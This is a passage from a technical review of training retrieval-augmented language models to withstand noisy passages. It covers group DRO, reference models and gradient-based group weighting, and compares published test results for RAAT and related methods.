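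The choice of reference is critical. In minimax regret, it is the lowest loss that any setting of the parameters could achieve on that context, $L_k^*$, and training minimizes the largest shortfall:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_k \; \big(L_k(\theta) - L_k^*\big)$$

Słowik and Bottou's suggestion for group DRO amounts to subtracting $L_k^*$ from each group's loss. Nobody knows $L_k^*$ for a large language model, so in practice the loss of a separately trained model has to replace it. DoReMi, a method for choosing a language model's mix of pretraining text, does this with two small models. It first trains a reference model, then trains the second model with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference, and uses the resulting weights to set the mix for a much larger model.

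If the reference model had trained only on golden passages, it would have a high loss with counterfactual noise because it hadn't trained on any, and the small excess of 0.1 could hide a problem that training would fix. The reference model also shouldn't train on the same questions. If it had memorized a wrong reference answer, its loss on that question would be low, and the excess would look large on a question the method is supposed to avoid.

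The reference model adds a lot of compute to a method like RAAT. If one unit is the compute for a forward pass, selection on the 4,500 training questions takes about 54,000 units over two epochs. Training a reference model on the average of all four contexts for the same number of epochs takes 108,000 units, and computing its losses takes another 18,000. A much smaller reference model would need less compute, but different contexts may be hard for it.

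Chen and colleagues avoid the extra model by comparing each subject's current loss with its own lowest loss so far. Their measure is the logarithm of the ratio of current to lowest loss, up to a limit. It is zero when a subject is at its lowest loss, however high that loss is. With ordinary group DRO on the raw losses, the whole training budget eventually went to programming, and instruction following got almost none even though it had slipped the most from its lowest loss.

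This measure is unusually well suited to detecting neglect. Suppose the loss with irrelevant noise fell to 0.3 and has since risen to 0.5, while the other three losses are at their lowest so far. Worst-case selection does not respond to the rise, because 0.5 is still far below the highest loss, 1.3. Chen and colleagues' measure is $\log(0.5/0.3) = 0.51$ for irrelevant noise and zero for the rest. If the weights start out equal and each is multiplied by the exponential of its measure, irrelevant noise gets a weight of 0.36 and the others get 0.21 each. However, a type that has never improved gets no extra weight, so training on it requires some other basis. Chen and colleagues start from weights that favor subjects in which the model has much left to learn and has recently improved quickly.

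Across the six benchmarks, the full method averaged 32.9 and ordinary group DRO 31.9. Excess loss doesn't seem to account for most of the improvement. Without it, the average was still 32.9, with a better score on one instruction-following test and slightly worse scores on the other five benchmarks. The average fell to 32.3 without the part that evens out the weights when differences are small enough to be random, and to 32.6 without the part that limits the effect of spikes. Each reduced version ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that anyone who applies group DRO to noise types should deal with noisy estimates before building a reference model.

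### Training on the group that helps the others

The method that did better than group DRO in the mislabelled data doesn't look for the highest loss. At each step, Piratla and colleagues favor the group whose gradient would most reduce the average loss of all the groups. If $g_i$ is the gradient for group $i$, a small step on group $j$ lowers the loss of group $i$ by an amount proportional to the dot product $g_i \cdot g_j$. The best group to train on is therefore

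$$j^* = \arg\max_j \sum_i g_i \cdot g_j$$

A group with random label errors tends to score low, because fitting the errors doesn't help any other group. Choosing one group at each step would be erratic, so the method keeps a weight for each group and multiplies it by the exponential of the group's score.

The lengths of the gradients vary too much to be useful, so in practice the method keeps only their directions and uses the losses to set the scale:

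$$\text{score}_j = \sum_i \sqrt{L_i L_j}\,\cos(g_i, g_j)$$

The losses alone no longer determine the weights. If the four gradients in the running example are all at right angles, training on one context doesn't lower the loss on the others. The scores then equal the losses (0.4, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.3), and the method behaves like group DRO. Now suppose the cosine is 0.8 between the gradients of any two of the first three contexts, but only 0.1 between each of these and the gradient for counterfactual noise. The table gives the scores and the weights after one update from equal weights, with a step size of 1.

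| Context | Score, no transfer | Weight | Score, with transfer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden alone | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.36 | 0.16 |
| With irrelevant noise | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.53 | 0.19 |
| With relevant noise | 1.10 | 0.31 | 2.34 | 0.44 |
| With counterfactual noise | 1.30 | 0.37 | 1.57 | 0.20 |

Relevant noise now gets the most weight, because training on it also helps with the golden passage alone and with irrelevant noise. Counterfactual noise has the highest loss, but training on it helps little with the other three cases.

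In a second artificial experiment, Piratla and colleagues gave three groups slightly different rules for the correct label, with the middle group's rule halfway between the other two. The outer groups had 499 and 2 examples. Group DRO split its training weight between these two groups, so half of the weight went to two examples. The new method trained mostly on the middle group, and its worst-group loss was 0.59, compared with 0.77 for Group DRO.

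The results were more mixed on larger datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs for CivilComments and three for the other datasets. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Average training | Group DRO | Piratla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 61.2 | 85.0 | 88.9 |
| CelebA | 45.2 | 86.1 | 90.0 |
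| MultiNLI | 69.0 | 76.6 | 76.1 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 70.0 | 69.1 |

The method did better than group DRO on the two image datasets and about as well on the two text datasets. In four other tests, on satellite and medical images, group DRO did worse than average training every time. The method came closer to average training in all four and slightly surpassed it in one, but most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

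The method doesn't guarantee a low loss for any particular group, which is a limitation for anyone who cares mainly about the worst noise type. Piratla and colleagues proved that it leads to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero, so it solves the same problem as average training through different steps. In the earlier example of two tied losses, the method would favor the counterfactual gradient because it lowers the average more than the relevant one does, even though a step on the counterfactual gradient alone raises the largest loss.

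It also takes a lot of compute and memory for a large model, since it needs a separate gradient for every group. For four contexts and seven billion parameters, storing the gradients at two bytes per number takes about 56 gigabytes. Measuring the gradients on a few hundred questions would take much less compute than training this way, and the cosines between them would be useful even to someone who kept RAAT's selection rule. A high cosine between the gradients for counterfactual and irrelevant contexts would mean that training on one helps with the other, while a negative cosine would mean that every counterfactual update makes the model slightly worse with irrelevant passages.

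## Tests of RAAT by other groups

Fang and colleagues always tested RAAT with a golden passage in the context and at most one other passage. Four other groups have since tested it on ordinary search results, which may lack the answer, mostly as a baseline for their own methods. Some found it scored higher than the untuned model, and one found it scored lower. In two of the four tests, simpler training did better than RAAT.

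### Comparison with training on a random search result

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and WebQuestions) and gave the models five search results per test question. Their description of RAAT includes the largest loss and the spread penalty but not the classification loss. The table gives EM averaged over the four datasets, and "Random search result" means each training question came with one passage drawn at random from its own search results.

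| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Golden passage alone | 39.34 | 46.01 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 |
| Random search result | 41.07 | 48.30 |
| Top search result | 41.66 | 49.15 |
| V-REx | 46.72 | 46.86 |

RAAT did slightly worse than a random search result on Llama-2 and 4 points worse on Llama-3. The Llama-2 result depends on WebQuestions, which has only 278 test questions but counts for a quarter of the average. RAAT was 5.8 points behind on that dataset, a difference of 16 questions. It did better on the other three datasets, which have about 25,000 test questions, averaging 41.96 against 40.61 for the random search result. On Llama-3, RAAT was still behind without WebQuestions, at 42.98 against 46.66.

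V-REx, the variance penalty, was far ahead on Llama-2, but its lead may not carry over to new data. After training on HotpotQA, the V-REx model scored 34.38 on that dataset, against 30.94 for the model trained on random search results. On two datasets that neither model had trained on, V-REx scored slightly lower, with 30.79 against 31.08 on Natural Questions and 59.57 against 60.42 on TriviaQA. V-REx also had a lower average than training on random search results did on Llama-3 and two Qwen models.

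### A score below the untuned model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result for RAAT in *CL-RAG* (later renamed *DACL-RAG*). They trained Llama-3-8B on 6,000 questions, 1,500 each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, and tested it with five search results per question. RAAT averaged 41.04 EM, almost 5 points below the same model without fine-tuning.

They then added noise to the test contexts. In one version, they replaced one of the five passages with one retrieved for another question. In the other, they rewrote one passage to make its facts false. The table shows how much each change lowered EM.

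| Training | EM | Loss with irrelevant noise | Loss with counterfactual noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.89 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| RAAT | 41.04 | 1.87 | 1.77 |
| Search results with a golden passage added | 50.94 | 1.58 | 2.69 |
| Top five search results | 55.66 | 2.18 | 2.03 |
| RetRobust | 55.90 | 2.05 | 1.74 |
| CL-RAG | 58.08 | 1.91 | 1.87 |

All the models lost similar amounts, and RAAT lost slightly more than the untuned model, so this test gives no evidence that RAAT makes a model more resistant to noise. But the test is weak because it changes only one of five passages. That passage sometimes contained the answer, so part of each loss comes from missing evidence, which training against noise can't restore.

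Answer format probably doesn't fully explain RAAT's low score, since format affects EM more than F1. RAAT's F1 was 9.3 points below the untuned model's (47.39 against 56.70), almost twice the difference in EM. The scoring method could still have contributed, because the group scored only the text after the word "Answer:", and a model that left this word out might have received no credit for a correct answer.

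### The opposite result with the same model

In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested RAAT on Llama-3-8B with five search results and found that it helped. Their main score counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. Averaged over three datasets and two retrievers, this score was 45.66 for the untuned model, 47.08 for RetRobust and 47.50 for RAAT.

The two groups used different main scores, but both also reported F1. They had three datasets and one retriever, Contriever, in common.

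| Dataset | Wang and colleagues: untuned | RAAT | Zhang and colleagues: untuned | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 53.37 | 40.39 | 42.82 | 43.85 |
| TriviaQA | 81.80 | 77.02 | 65.43 | 66.94 |
| HotpotQA | 39.46 | 30.26 | 34.08 | 36.12 |

RAAT lowered F1 in one test and raised it in the other. The strength of the base model can't explain this, because both tests used the same model. The golden passage can't explain it either, because RAAT's training contexts include one by design. The untuned model's scores differ by up to 16 points between the tests, so the prompts or the test questions must have differed a lot.

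The training settings may also have contributed to RAAT's low score. Wang and colleagues trained every method with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, at a learning rate of 0.0001. That is 20 times the rate Fang and colleagues used, although LoRA normally needs a higher rate. Large steps are especially risky for worst-case selection when two losses are nearly tied. Rerunning RAAT at several learning rates would show whether the learning rate caused the low score.

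Zhang and colleagues mainly studied whether a model's answers depend on passage order. When they shuffled the five passages, RAAT's score fell by 1.8 points on Natural Questions, 3.4 on TriviaQA and 3.8 on HotpotQA. RetRobust's fell by 3.8, 2.0 and 2.3 points on the same datasets. On TriviaQA, RAAT scored 62.19 after shuffling, below the untuned model's 63.89 with the original order. RAAT trains on at most two passages at a time, so it gives a model little practice with longer lists.

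### Questions whose passages lack the answer

Wang and colleagues attribute RAAT's low score to its training contexts, which all contained a golden passage, while ordinary search results often lack one. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on this in *Divide-Then-Align*. They tested RAAT on Llama-2-7B with three search results for each of 3,000 questions. They sorted the questions by whether the untuned model could answer without passages and whether the search results contained the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The shares of questions are approximate and come from the full test sets.

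| Where the answer is | Share of questions | Untuned | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the passages | 44% | 49.9 | 61.7 |
| Only in the model's memory | 7% | 85.8 | 76.3 |
| In either or both | 66% | 64.1 | 70.2 |

RAAT made the model better at using passages that contain the answer but worse at ignoring passages that don't, as one would expect from training that always includes a golden passage. The gain affects the overall score more than the loss does because it applies to about six times as many questions.

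The loss is less certain than the gain. It amounts to about 20 questions, and the comparison favors the untuned model because Sun and colleagues used that model's correct answers to choose the questions in the group. However, RetRobust, whose training contexts often lack a golden passage, had the opposite effect on Llama-2-13B, raising accuracy from 82.1% to 90.0% on questions the model could answer only from memory.

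The loss also seems to be reversible. Sun and colleagues trained the RAAT model further on pairs of better and worse answers, including answers to questions that it could answer only from memory. In a version not trained to abstain, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 84.5% on those questions and from 61.7% to 64.0% on questions that needed the passages. A model can therefore learn to use good passages without becoming worse at ignoring bad ones.

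For the remaining third of the questions, neither the passages nor the model's memory had the answer. Sun and colleagues count any reply other than "I don't know" as an error in these cases. Neither RAAT nor the untuned model ever abstained, even though the group told RAAT that it could. RAAT's training doesn't teach it to abstain, because every training context contains the answer.

A model that always answers can score at most about 66% on this test. The untuned model scored 42.2% and RAAT 46.2%. The group's full method, which also trains the model to abstain, raised RAAT's score to 64.1%. About 42 points came from correct answers and 22 from justified abstentions, so the model answered fewer questions correctly than it did with RAAT alone. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

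### How much the golden passage explains

Ding and colleagues varied the number of golden passages directly. They trained models on three passages per question and replaced golden passages with random search results, some of which may also have contained the answer. The table gives average EM.

| Training passages | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 golden | 42.01 | 45.51 |
| 2 golden, 1 random | 42.46 | 45.78 |
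| 1 golden, 2 random | 43.01 | 46.35 |
| 3 random | 43.76 | 47.01 |

Scores on both models rose with every golden passage removed. This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation, but the effect is small. Replacing the last golden passage raised EM by only 0.7 points on each model. With a single training passage, switching from golden to random raised the score by 2.3 points on Llama-3. RAAT was 4.0 points behind the random search result on that model, so the golden passage probably explains only part of the difference.

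The same is true of Wang and colleagues' own results. Adding a golden passage to the search results lowered EM by 4.7 points, from 55.66 to 50.94. RAAT scored a further 9.9 points lower, and the golden passage can't explain that difference because both methods guarantee one.

Shen et al. (2024), in *Assessing “Implicit” Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning on a mixture of golden and distracting contexts made models more robust without making them worse at extracting correct answers. CL-RAG trains first on contexts with at least two passages that contain the answer, then on ordinary search results, and finally on contexts with planted noise. It scored best in the group's comparison, and its performance fell when the researchers removed the easy-to-hard ordering. RAAT instead starts with the hardest context for each question.

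### Whether the selection rule is at fault

None of the four groups trained a model on RAAT's four contexts with equal weights, or on one of those contexts chosen at random. Their results therefore can't isolate the effect of selecting the context with the largest loss.

The closest comparison is between RAAT and training on the golden passage alone, because both guarantee a golden passage. In Ding and colleagues' tests, RAAT scored 1.3 points higher on Llama-2 and 1.7 points lower on Llama-3. RAAT adds both noise passages and selection, so either could be responsible for the difference.

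Some of the other differences between RAAT and the simpler methods look harmless on their own. The version of RetRobust that Wang and colleagues used mixes irrelevant and counterfactual passages into the search results. It scored about the same as training on the top five results, so exposure to these types of noise doesn't seem to hurt performance. Short training contexts don't always hurt it either. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, Llama-3 did better after training on one random search result (48.30) than on three (47.01), though Llama-2 did worse (41.07 against 43.76).

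The remaining possible causes of the very low score are the selection rule, RAAT's two additional loss terms and the training settings. This evidence against the selection rule is weak because it combines experiments with different prompts and data. Zhang and colleagues also found that RAAT slightly outperformed RetRobust, which would be surprising if selection were always harmful.

### Stronger base models

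Ding and colleagues conclude that elaborate training against noise helps less as models get stronger. RAAT's results fit this conclusion, since RAAT beat training on the golden passage alone with Llama-2 but not with Llama-3. The test by Zhang and colleagues is also consistent with it. The table shows how much each method changed the untuned model's average score, which was 45.66 for Llama-3-8B and 48.08 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

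| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| RAAT | +1.84 | −0.14 |
| RetRobust | +1.42 | −0.61 |
| ATM | +3.16 | +1.16 |
| Stable-RAG | +6.68 | +2.19 |

The gain from every method was at least 2 points smaller on Qwen3, the stronger model, than on the Llama model, so the decline isn't specific to RAAT. ATM and Stable-RAG still improved Qwen3, but RAAT and RetRobust didn't. Two models are too few to separate the effect of model strength from other differences between the Llama and Qwen families.

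In the test by Wang and colleagues, the same Llama-3 model that did so badly with RAAT gained 5 points from training with an added golden passage, 10 from training with the top five search results and 12 from CL-RAG. The model had plenty of room to improve, so its strength can't explain RAAT's poor result.

It's also unclear whether the benefit of better training data keeps shrinking as models grow. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of six sizes on golden passages, top search results, random search results and the RetRobust mixture. On Natural Questions, the gap in EM between the best and worst training data was 3.1 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 1.0 at 1.5 billion. It then stayed roughly level, at 0.7 for 3 billion, 1.0 for 7 billion, 0.8 for 32 billion and 1.1 for 72 billion. For Llama-3-70B, the gap was 2.3 points. The comparison didn't include RAAT, and nobody seems to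 have published a test of RAAT on a model with more than 8 billion parameters or on any model released in 2026.

### Newer adversarial methods

RAAT's passages stay fixed, whereas ATM uses a second model, the attacker, to produce misleading passages and adapt them over several rounds as the answering model improves. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ATM beat RAAT by 1.3 points on both Llama-3 and Qwen3. This may mean that changing the passages is more useful than choosing among fixed ones, but the methods also differ in other ways.

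In *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach for systems that search several times before answering. They argue that models trained on predetermined noisy contexts adapt poorly to long and complicated ones. Their method repeatedly rewrites the noise to lower a reward model's score for the answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise that score. It starts with easy samples and moves to harder ones to keep training stable.
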